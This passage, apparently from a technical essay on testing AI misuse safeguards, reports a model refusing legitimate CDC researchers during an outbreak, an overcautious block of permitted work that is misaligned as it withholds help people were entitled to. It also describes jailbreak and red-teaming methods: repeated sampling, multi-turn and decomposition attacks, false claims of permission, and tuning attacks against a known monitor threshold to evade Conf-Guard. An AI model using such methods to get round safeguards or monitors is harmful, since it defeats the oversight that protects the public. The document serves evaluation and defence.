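A better attacker can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur imagines a red team that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on the unsafe system and 0.05% on the safe one would have to fail about 4,400 times in a row to raise the odds as much. A tester rarely knows these percentages, but they matter because a team that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

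### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try many times is likely to succeed even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 10,000 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, and the expected number of successes is ten.

The table shows the chance of at least one success if the true rate is exactly at the bound.

| Clean trials in the test | Bound | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
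|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The true rate may be well below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show this. To limit an attacker's overall chance of success to 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make. For a covert attack, one trial includes every message in every session, so even 3,000 trials may be expensive.

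In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating a request affects compliance. They sent five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable reply, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

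Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes, because 10,000 replies per request give it many chances to be wrong.

The formula for repeated attempts assumes a fixed chance of success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the formula may not apply to adaptive attacks or to requests that differ in difficulty.

### Related trials

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Testers often reach a large number of trials by repeating a small set of tasks, for example 60 harmful tasks with 50 attempts each. If the model firmly refuses a task, the fiftieth refusal adds very little information beyond the first few.

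The within-group correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the results of attempts at the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different tasks, and 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task. With 50 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 508 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

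| Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent trials | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2,013 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 508 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% |

This correction is approximate, and slightly conservative for a test with no successful jailbreaks. In the worst case at a correlation of 0.1, jailbreaks succeed on a tenth of attempts for about 5% of tasks and never for the rest, so the exact bound is about 0.5%.

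More attempts at the same 60 tasks would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.1, they can never be worth more than 600 independent trials. Adding tasks is much more useful, since 3,000 different tasks with one attempt each would avoid this problem. The tasks could still be related in other ways, for example if one person wrote them all or if every attack used the same template.

The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same. The tester could use an estimate from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed, but the new version may behave differently. The safest option is to count only the tasks and report a bound of 5%.

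### Forecasting rare failures

Since direct testing needs so many trials, several groups have tried to predict rare failures from smaller tests.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted how many of 159 harmful requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts, using only 100 attempts at each. Simply applying the repeated-attempts formula to each request's observed success rate usually gives too low a prediction, because it treats a request that failed 100 times as though it could never succeed.

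Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fitted it to the results. The share of requests that still fail after *N* attempts is roughly the share after *n* attempts multiplied by (*n*/*N*)^*α*, where *α* comes from the fit. If 30% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, about 12% will still fail after 1,000.

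Across 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. This is good evidence for a tenfold extrapolation against weak defences, but in every combination more than 70% of requests eventually succeeded. If none had succeeded in the first 100 attempts, there would have been no successes to extrapolate from, and the fit would have predicted a success rate of zero. The fitted values also apply only to the attacker, model, judge and requests tested.

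*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method that can work before any attack succeeds. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour. A query may fail every time in a small test and still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. When researchers can read the probabilities a model assigns to its words, they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply without waiting for the model to produce it.

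The largest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. They then fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

In an invented example, the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If that trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, and the highest probability reaches about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A developer could therefore anticipate failures at a scale that it never tested.

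The researchers tested this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

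A factor of ten is large for a safety claim, and a forecast that is too low in a third of cases can't serve as a bound. Such forecasts are more useful as a warning that a model with no failures in testing may still fail on later queries. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence rather than of any useful answer. The researchers covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and did not study attackers who adapt.

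Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a single query more efficiently. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the difference in how likely each reply is under the two versions. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely there as in the original. The estimate for the original is then 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 replies on average to find one harmful reply.

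This method requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model only the developer could use it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one version of a query is a poor guide to the probability for another.

All three studies used single requests rather than long conversations. To estimate a multi-turn attack's chance of success, a tester would have to rerun the whole conversation, because a different reply at the second turn can change everything that follows.

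### Certifying a distribution of conversations

Wang and colleagues, who prefer low-probability claims to claims of no failure, applied statistical bounds to whole conversations. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime.
2. For each goal, have language models write related but less harmful questions, and keep 100 of them.
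3. Build a graph that links two questions if their similarity score is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions are related but not near copies.
4. Sample 50 conversations of five questions each, without repeating a question within a conversation.
5. Have GPT-4o judge whether any reply reveals the harmful goal.
6. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a sampled conversation does so.

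They sampled conversations in four ways:

| Sampling method | How it chooses the questions |
|---|---|
| Random with jailbreaks | Picks questions at random and adds a jailbreak prompt before each with a probability of 20% |
| Path | Follows links in the graph, so each question is related to the next |
| Path to a target | Does the same, but ends with a question close to the harmful goal |
| Adaptive | Favours questions closer to the goal after an answer, and questions further from it after a refusal |

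One goal combined with one sampling method is a specification, and each specification has its own 50 samples and its own interval.

The intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method, which works for small samples because it does not rely on a normal approximation. If *k* of *n* conversations are harmful, the lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more harmful conversations would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which *k* or fewer would. The limits are about 0.05% and 10.6% for one harmful conversation in 50, and 0% and about 7.1% for none in 50.

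The next table shows the median limits across all the goals in each field for two of the four sampling methods.

| Model | Chemistry and biology, random | Chemistry and biology, adaptive | Cybercrime, random | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
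| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

These models are now old, but the intervals separated the weakest from the strongest. Even with only 50 samples per goal, a lower bound of 72.1% for DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence that the model is seriously vulnerable to these conversations.

Wang and colleagues also compared their results with fixed five-question conversations built from the same questions. In 170 of the 1,360 combinations of model and specification (about 13%), the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the fixed conversations' success rate, so sampling new sequences revealed clearly higher risk. In most cases, the main benefit was a measure of uncertainty, which a success rate alone does not provide.

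### Why the best interval is no proof of safety

Claude Sonnet 4's interval in chemistry and biology, 0.1% to 10.6%, was the lowest in the study. It is the interval for one harmful conversation in 50, with the lower limit rounded up. It is also the median across 28 goals, so the judge must have flagged at least one conversation as harmful for at least half of them. The no-failure claim is therefore false for this model, unless the judge was wrong. One mistaken flag per goal would produce the same interval.

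At the upper limit, where 10.6% of conversations succeed, an attacker who holds 20 independent conversations has about an 89% chance of at least one success. At the lower limit, the chance is about 1%, and the test can't distinguish between these two cases.

Ten harmful conversations in 500, which is also 2%, would narrow the interval to about 1.0% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues chose 50 samples as a compromise between cost and precision, and they report that the intervals changed little beyond that. Fifty samples may be enough to rank models, but not to certify a low failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is often zero unless the sample is extremely large, so a small test can't prove that a model is unsafe either.

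A larger sample would still cover only the conversations that the sampling method produces, in the proportions in which it produces them. For gpt-oss-120b in cybercrime, the random and adaptive intervals don't overlap, although the model and the 100 questions per goal were the same. If a developer published only the random interval, a customer would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who uses the adaptive method.

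A bound can extend to another attacker if that attacker's distribution over conversations is similar enough to the sampling method's. If the attacker is at most *r* times as likely as the sampling method to hold any given conversation, its chance of success is at most *r* times the bound. With a bound of 10.6%, the limit is 53% for an *r* of 5, and for an *r* of 10 it exceeds 100% and is useless. A real attacker can write questions that are not in the graph, which the sampling method never produces. In that case no *r* is large enough, and the certificate gives no limit.

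Wang and colleagues found that adding questions to the set had little effect on the bounds for one goal and one model. This suggests that 100 questions adequately represent what their question writers produce, though it doesn't show that they represent what a skilled attacker would ask.

### Conf-Guard's guarantee

Wang and colleagues measure the risk of a model as it stands. *Conf-Guard*, by researchers at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, instead adjusts a monitor until it meets a chosen target. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past examples without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution.

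The monitor scores each turn, and a low score means the turn looks suspicious. The score can combine a safety classifier's output with a measure of how unusual the text is compared with a collection of innocent turns. If the score is at or below the threshold, the monitor ends the conversation before the user sees the reply.

To set the threshold, the developer collects attacks and marks the first harmful reply in each. An attack's critical value is the lowest threshold that would have stopped it before that reply. For *n* attacks and a target of *γ*, the developer chooses the lowest threshold that stops at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of them in time.

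Suppose nine attacks have critical values of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.1, 3.6, 4.1 and 6.0, and the target is 80%. The threshold must stop (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 attacks, so the developer sets it at 4.1.

By the theorem, the monitor will stop a new attack in time with probability at least *γ* if the new attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, meaning that reordering all ten attacks would not change their joint probability. The new attack's critical value is then equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks from lowest to highest. The monitor stops the attack in time if that value is among the lowest eight, which happens 80% of the time.

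The extra 1 in the formula makes high targets demanding:

| Calibration attacks | Target | Attacks the threshold must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 96 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 101, which is impossible |
| 999 | 99.9% | 999 |
| Any number *n* | 100% | *n* + 1, which is impossible |

If no threshold meets the requirement, the rule stops every conversation at the start, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the product useless. To avoid this, a developer with a 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration attacks, and no number is enough for a 100% target.

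The probability in the theorem is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 100 attacks and a 95% target, about one set in 20 would give a threshold that stops less than roughly 91% of new attacks. The developer would need a threshold that stops 99 of the 100 calibration attacks, rather than 96, to be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of new attacks.

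### How much Conf-Guard blocked

The researchers tested the monitor on attacks written by GPT-4.1 and by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on human-written attacks from the set published by Li, Han and colleagues. The table shows results with WildGuard as the safety classifier, at the setting where the monitor wrongly stopped 5% of innocent conversations. The researchers had told the target model to comply at the end of each attack, so the figures measure the monitor rather than the model's refusals.

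| Who wrote the attacks | Guaranteed block rate | Measured block rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| People | 44.5% | 52.8% |

The measured rates closely match the guarantees, and the small shortfall in the first row is within sampling error. The theorem therefore seems to work as intended when the new attacks come from the same source as the calibration attacks.

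The guarantee is much weaker for human-written attacks. Allowing 15% false refusals raised the measured block rate to 81%, but few products could turn away 15% of innocent users. The innocent conversations in the human-written set also came from real people, while a model wrote those in the other two sets, so part of the difference may come from innocent conversations that are harder to distinguish from attacks rather than from harder attacks.

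When the target model could refuse normally, about 51% of the human-written attacks succeeded without effective monitoring, compared with 19.8% with the best version of the monitor. The monitor stopped about three-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a useful improvement but far from full defence.

The guarantee can hold trivially for decomposition attacks. If no single reply is harmful, none is marked, and the attack counts as stopped in time even if the monitor never acts. To avoid this, a developer would need to mark the turn at which the combined answers become dangerous and treat all the attacker's sessions as one conversation.

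### Attackers who adapt after deployment

The Conf-Guard paper argues that people easily mistake exchangeability for a much stronger assumption than it is. It applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them, so an attacker can change approach after every reply without violating it. In the paper's example, a developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and asks each to do their best. The resulting conversations are exchangeable, and a developer could do much the same by hiring randomly chosen red teams.

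This is a good answer to the objection that attackers adapt during a conversation, but it does not cover attackers who adapt to the finished monitor. The calibration attackers worked before the threshold was set, while an attacker on the live product can see which conversations the monitor ends.

In the example with nine calibration attacks, the threshold is 4.1. If an attacker tries different versions of an attack until one gets through, that version's critical value must be above 4.1, and the attacker can keep using it. The monitor will then stop none of these attacks, although the guarantee was 80%. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds, because the attacker chose the new attack for passing the threshold. Someone with a copy of a public classifier such as WildGuard could do much of this searching without sending the provider any messages.

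The researchers tested a milder change by calibrating the monitor on ten attack strategies and testing it on three others, including Crescendo. The guarantee usually held, but it sometimes failed, for example with one of the smaller classifiers. This suggests some robustness to unfamiliar strategies. However, the same model wrote all the attacks, and none of them responded to the monitor. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded against defences with reported failure rates near zero, which is a reason to expect much larger drops in performance when attacks are adapted to the monitor.

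A developer could instead fix the threshold first and then hire new people to attack the complete system. If the developer draws them at random from a defined pool and 4 out of 100 succeed, the 95% upper bound for that pool is about 8.9%. This bound accounts for adaptation, because the attackers could study the monitor before their final attempt. It would not cover attackers with more time or skill than those in the pool, or techniques that nobody in the pool knew.

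The developer could also recalibrate regularly with attacks found on the live product. But it would only have the attacks it had noticed, which are likely to be easier to detect. A threshold based on them could meet its target for those attacks while missing most of the attacks that matter.

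## Testing deployed systems and assembling the evidence

Customers use a model together with its filters, monitors and account checks, so testing one of these parts alone doesn't show whether the finished product resists attack. Finding out requires attacking the product through ordinary accounts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in spring 2026 and released its results on November 18.

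### The Government Accountability Office's undercover tests

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the four most used platforms. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The published results label the platforms A to D without revealing which is which.

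*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised follow-up messages based on the replies. They planned to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

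All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours. Every time, the investigators triggered safeguards, including refusals, content removal and account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques.

GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It judged all four sets of information viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan based on them. The information contained mistakes, such as misplaced roads on a map, and GAO could not safely verify every step.

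The information was not new, but GAO reports that the platforms combined it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This suggests considerable misuse uplift. But all four tests used one of the platforms, so there was no comparison with an investigator who had only a search engine or a weak open model.

The companies mostly replied that they keep improving their safeguards. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that it has separate moderation policies for paid US accounts, the type GAO had used. Testers should therefore report the type of account as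 well as the model.

### What the four tests prove

"Covert" in GAO's title means that the testers went undercover, not that their messages looked harmless. Since the investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, the tests are only indirect evidence about attacks designed to avoid suspicion. They do show that a product can detect a harmful request and still fail to stop the person who sent it.

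The four successful attacks refute the claim that any of the four products, as it stood in spring 2026, never fails. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each product, which is too few trials to estimate a success rate. One success in one trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. The products also can't be ranked, because each was randomly assigned only one of the two scenarios.

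OpenAI's reply shows that test results depend heavily on whether success is measured per response or over the whole test. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO looked at what the investigator had at the end and counted the whole test as a failure of the safeguards. OpenAI also applied its own policy rather than GAO's standard of viability, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer that published only the 0.9% figure would give customers the wrong impression.

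GAO also could not observe the monitors. One company suspended the undercover account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. With the companies' logs, it might have been able to find out, and could also have checked whether a monitor had flagged the investigators during testing.

### Cisco's five-turn test and the logs of real attackers

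*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports another test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Cisco researchers gradually steered conversations around the models' restrictions and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns.

This shows that a successful attack can be short, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The 88% success rate in the article's headline probably comes from Conley and Chang's earlier comparison of 15 models, where it was the rate for a Grok model rather than for any of these three chatbots.

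Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Safeguards can therefore fail to stop an attacker and still block scientists with an urgent and legitimate need. A test that only counts successful attacks would miss these mistaken refusals.

Researchers wrote the attacks in all these tests, so real attackers might behave differently. To study real attackers, Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected logs they had left on computers running AI coding assistants, and published its analysis in August 2026. Cisco sells security products, so the message of both its studies helps its business. The logs are still useful because they record what attackers did outside a laboratory.

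Some attackers split risky work across sessions and files, as researchers do in simulated decomposition attacks. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an operation that divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents so that none had the full objective. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues simulated a similarly structured attack, in which a planner gave narrow tasks to other agents.

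Many attackers didn't need elaborate methods. Talos found no sophisticated disguises, and an unverified claim of permission was often enough. A test limited to ingenious attacks could therefore miss the most common methods. Testers should let simulated attackers lie about who they are and what they own, starting with simple lies.

A judge that counted refusals would treat two other cases in the logs as successes for the safeguards, though the refusals gave little protection in either. In one, the model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool the attacker wanted. In the other, the refusal did work, but the attacker switched to an uncensored model and completed the task.

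Talos also found that skilled attackers achieved much more with AI than novices. Testing with only novices would therefore underestimate the risk from experts, while testing with only experts could overestimate what most attackers can do.

The logs can't show how common any of these methods is, because Talos could study only attackers who made mistakes and left logs behind, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. The logs also come from coding assistants, so they are better evidence about cybercrime than about biological weapons.

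### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute found one in every system it tested.

The time needed to jailbreak some models has risen sharply. For biological misuse, it increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025).

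This is good evidence that developers can make attacks harder, but the improvement was uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quoted only the first figure would mislead people about the whole product. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, so more capable models were not reliably safer. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment instead.

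The time experts took is only an upper limit on the effort an attack needs, and seven hours is less than a normal working day. An attacker can reuse or share a universal jailbreak, so one may produce hundreds of harmful answers before the developer fixes the weakness. The figures are also a year old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### Anthropic's bounty tests

A bounty test invites many people to attack a system and pays those who succeed. Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers this way. These classifiers are input and output filters trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

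*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test. Over about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but this early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the test did not show that a useful product could be equally secure.

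Anthropic then reduced the unnecessary refusals and opened a public demonstration with eight questions in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

Participants spent a combined 3,700 hours trying to break this version, but that total includes the time of hundreds of people who failed, so it overstates how long a successful attack takes. The demonstration lasted about a week, so the winner needed at most a week. A report on a bounty test should give the time each successful participant spent, since that is closer to the time an attacker would need.

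The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads each reply in the context of the conversation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this result is much more useful than the first.

In the first test and the test of the later system, participants had to find one approach that worked on every question, while in the public demonstration they could use any means to get through all eight levels. None of the tests measured how easily an attacker could get a single answer, and a decomposition attack spread across several accounts might not look like a jailbreak. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the systems resist reusable jailbreaks than that they resist covert attacks on one task.

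### From test results to a safety case

None of these results alone can show that a product is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft.

AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps that lead to such an argument:

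1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, including which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they are meant to meet those requirements.
3. Collect and document evidence that they do.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The order is important. A developer that sets the requirements after seeing the results can always choose ones that the system meets.

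Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a hypothetical developer's argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer first hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort they need. It then enters this estimate into a mathematical model of how many real attackers the extra effort would deter. After release, it keeps updating the estimate so it can respond if the risk rises.

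In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model without safeguards would enable 20 people a year to complete a harmful task that they could not otherwise complete. Testers needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards, and experts estimate that 90% of the 20 people would give up sooner. With the safeguards, the expected number therefore falls to two a year. If the developer has justified a limit of three a year, the risk is acceptable.

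Now suppose that someone publishes a working jailbreak, and the developer takes 30 days to fix it. During that month the safeguards deter nobody, so the yearly total becomes

2 × 335/365 + 20 × 30/365 ≈ 3.5,

which exceeds the limit. If the developer fixes the problem in three days, the total is about 2.1. The speed of the response can therefore decide whether the argument holds, even though no test of the model before release measures it.

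The weakest number in the example is the 90% of attackers who give up, because testers can measure how long an attack takes but not how many real attackers would persist that long. If only 80% gave up, the expected number would be four, and the argument would fail even with the same test results. Talos's logs include one attacker who kept arguing with a model that refused and another who switched to a different model, but a few cases aren't enough to estimate a percentage. A developer should therefore show how the conclusion changes under less favourable estimates.

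### A complete test design

In the following design, an independent organisation tests a claim that could support such an argument: "A skilled attacker with 20 accounts and 100 hours has at most a 5% chance of completing a harmful task of this kind. The system refuses at most 1% of innocent requests for the same information, and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of innocent accounts." The numbers are illustrative.

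| Step | Choice in this example | What only the developer can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The three limits above, published before the test | Nothing |
| Tasks | 120 tasks written by experts: 20 for practice and 100 hidden | A version of the model without safeguards |
| Attackers and budget | 100 specialists drawn at random from a defined pool, with one hidden task, 20 accounts and 100 hours each | Permission to attack the product through 2,000 accounts |
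| Judge | Two experts assess every combined answer, and a third settles disagreements | Nothing |
| Innocent traffic | 1,000 requests from people who work in the field, and 10,000 real account histories | The account histories, and a way to run the monitors on them |
| Account-level test | The tester compares the flagged accounts with a sealed list of the attackers' accounts | Every flag, with the time it was raised |
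| Stopping rule | An attack ends on success or after 100 hours, and a second successful attack ends the test | Nothing |
| Retesting | A short test after each update and a full test after major changes | Notice of updates, and early access to new versions |

#### Tasks

The tasks have to meet the three criteria described earlier. To check that a strong model could do them, specialists try them on a version of the model without safeguards. If they can't get that version to do the tasks, failing to jailbreak the model in the main test wouldn't show that its safeguards work. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed model unless the developer gives them access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has already given AISI access to test models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal monitors.

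The hidden tasks can be used only once, because the attackers send their messages through the developer's servers. The developer could work out the tasks from its logs and train the next model to refuse them.

#### Attackers and budget

The number of attackers needed depends on the claim being tested. If at most one of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is at most about 4.7%, just under the limit. With two successes, the bound is about 6.2%, so the system fails. A claim of 2% would require 149 attacks with no successes.

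A test that gives 100 attackers 100 hours each could take 10,000 hours, about three times the total for Anthropic's first bounty test. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1 million. Testing the 2% claim would cost about $1.5 million. A good system might still fail by bad luck. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be a 26% chance of two or more of the 100 attackers succeeding.

The attackers may use any public tool, including automated attackers and open models. They may also lie about their purpose and pay for subscriptions, as GAO's investigators did. A bonus for success gives them a reason to keep trying. They work separately, because sharing techniques would make the 100 results depend on one another.

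Real attackers, however, share techniques, so after the main test the tester tries any successful technique on the other 99 tasks. If only one attacker succeeded but the same technique then worked on 80 more tasks, the system would meet the 5% limit and still be easy to break once the technique became public. The rules should state in advance that the whole system fails if any one technique works on more than, say, ten tasks.

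#### Judging

With only 100 combined answers, experts can read them all, so the tester doesn't need to correct for a model judge's mistakes. The tester mixes in answers from the unguarded model and from a weak model, without telling the experts which are which. If the experts reject most of the unguarded model's correct answers, their standard is too strict to detect a successful attack.

For each task an attacker completes, the tester also needs to check whether it could have been done without the product. Three new specialists each get 100 hours to attempt the task with the best open model and a search engine. If they succeed, the tester still counts the attack as a breach of the safeguards, but lists it separately as one without clear uplift. This comparison is feasible because it covers only the successful attacks.

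#### Innocent traffic

The 1,000 innocent requests should come from 1,000 different people, such as students, doctors and public health researchers who need information that attackers also want. The system passes if it refuses at most four, which gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the refusal rate for such requests. The testers can send these requests through ordinary accounts.

To measure how often accounts are wrongly flagged, the developer has to run its monitors on real account histories, with the safeguards set exactly as they are for the attackers. Four wrong flags among 10,000 accounts give an upper bound of about 0.09% on the rate of wrong flags. Someone independent should review the flagged histories under strict privacy rules, because the developer has an interest in labelling a wrongly flagged customer as suspicious. Readers also need to consider the base rate of attackers when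 interpreting the result.

#### The account-level test

The developer must agree to the test, but the staff who run its monitors should not know which accounts belong to attackers, because they could watch those accounts more closely than they would a real attacker's. An independent person keeps the list of accounts instead. After the attacks end, the developer gives this person every flag from the test period, with account names replaced by codes, and the person matches them to the list.

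The test shows how many attackers the monitors flagged, how many of each attacker's 20 accounts they linked, and whether they did so before the attacker had all the answers they needed. Suppose no attack succeeds, but the monitors flag only ten of the 100 attackers. The other 90 fail for other reasons, such as the model's refusals or their own mistakes. The developer could not attribute this result to its account monitoring, and many attackers might get through if the model's refusal policy were slightly weaker.

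This step depends most on the developer, because only the developer has the records of what its monitors detected.

#### Stopping and retesting

The tester can't respond to a disappointing result by adding attacks to the first 100 or by repeating the test until the system passes. If the true success rate of attacks is 5%, a system has about a 4% chance of passing a single test by luck and about a 31% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The tester should register each test before it begins and publish every result.

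If an attacker obtains dangerous information, the attack ends immediately and the tester tells the developer privately. The developer may fix the weakness, but the fixed system is a new version, and the original result still applies to the old one.

Models and safeguards change often, and a full test after every update would be too expensive. After a small update, the tester can replay earlier successful attacks, run automated attackers on the practice tasks and measure refusals of innocent requests again. This short test can only reveal that something has become worse. A good score doesn't renew the 5% bound, since developers can train on known attacks.

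The developer should run another full test with new hidden tasks when it introduces a new model, makes a major change to the safeguards, adds a feature such as memory between sessions, or sees clearly worse results on the short test. Until then, it should attach the date and version to its claim so that customers don't take a result for an old product as evidence about the one they are using.
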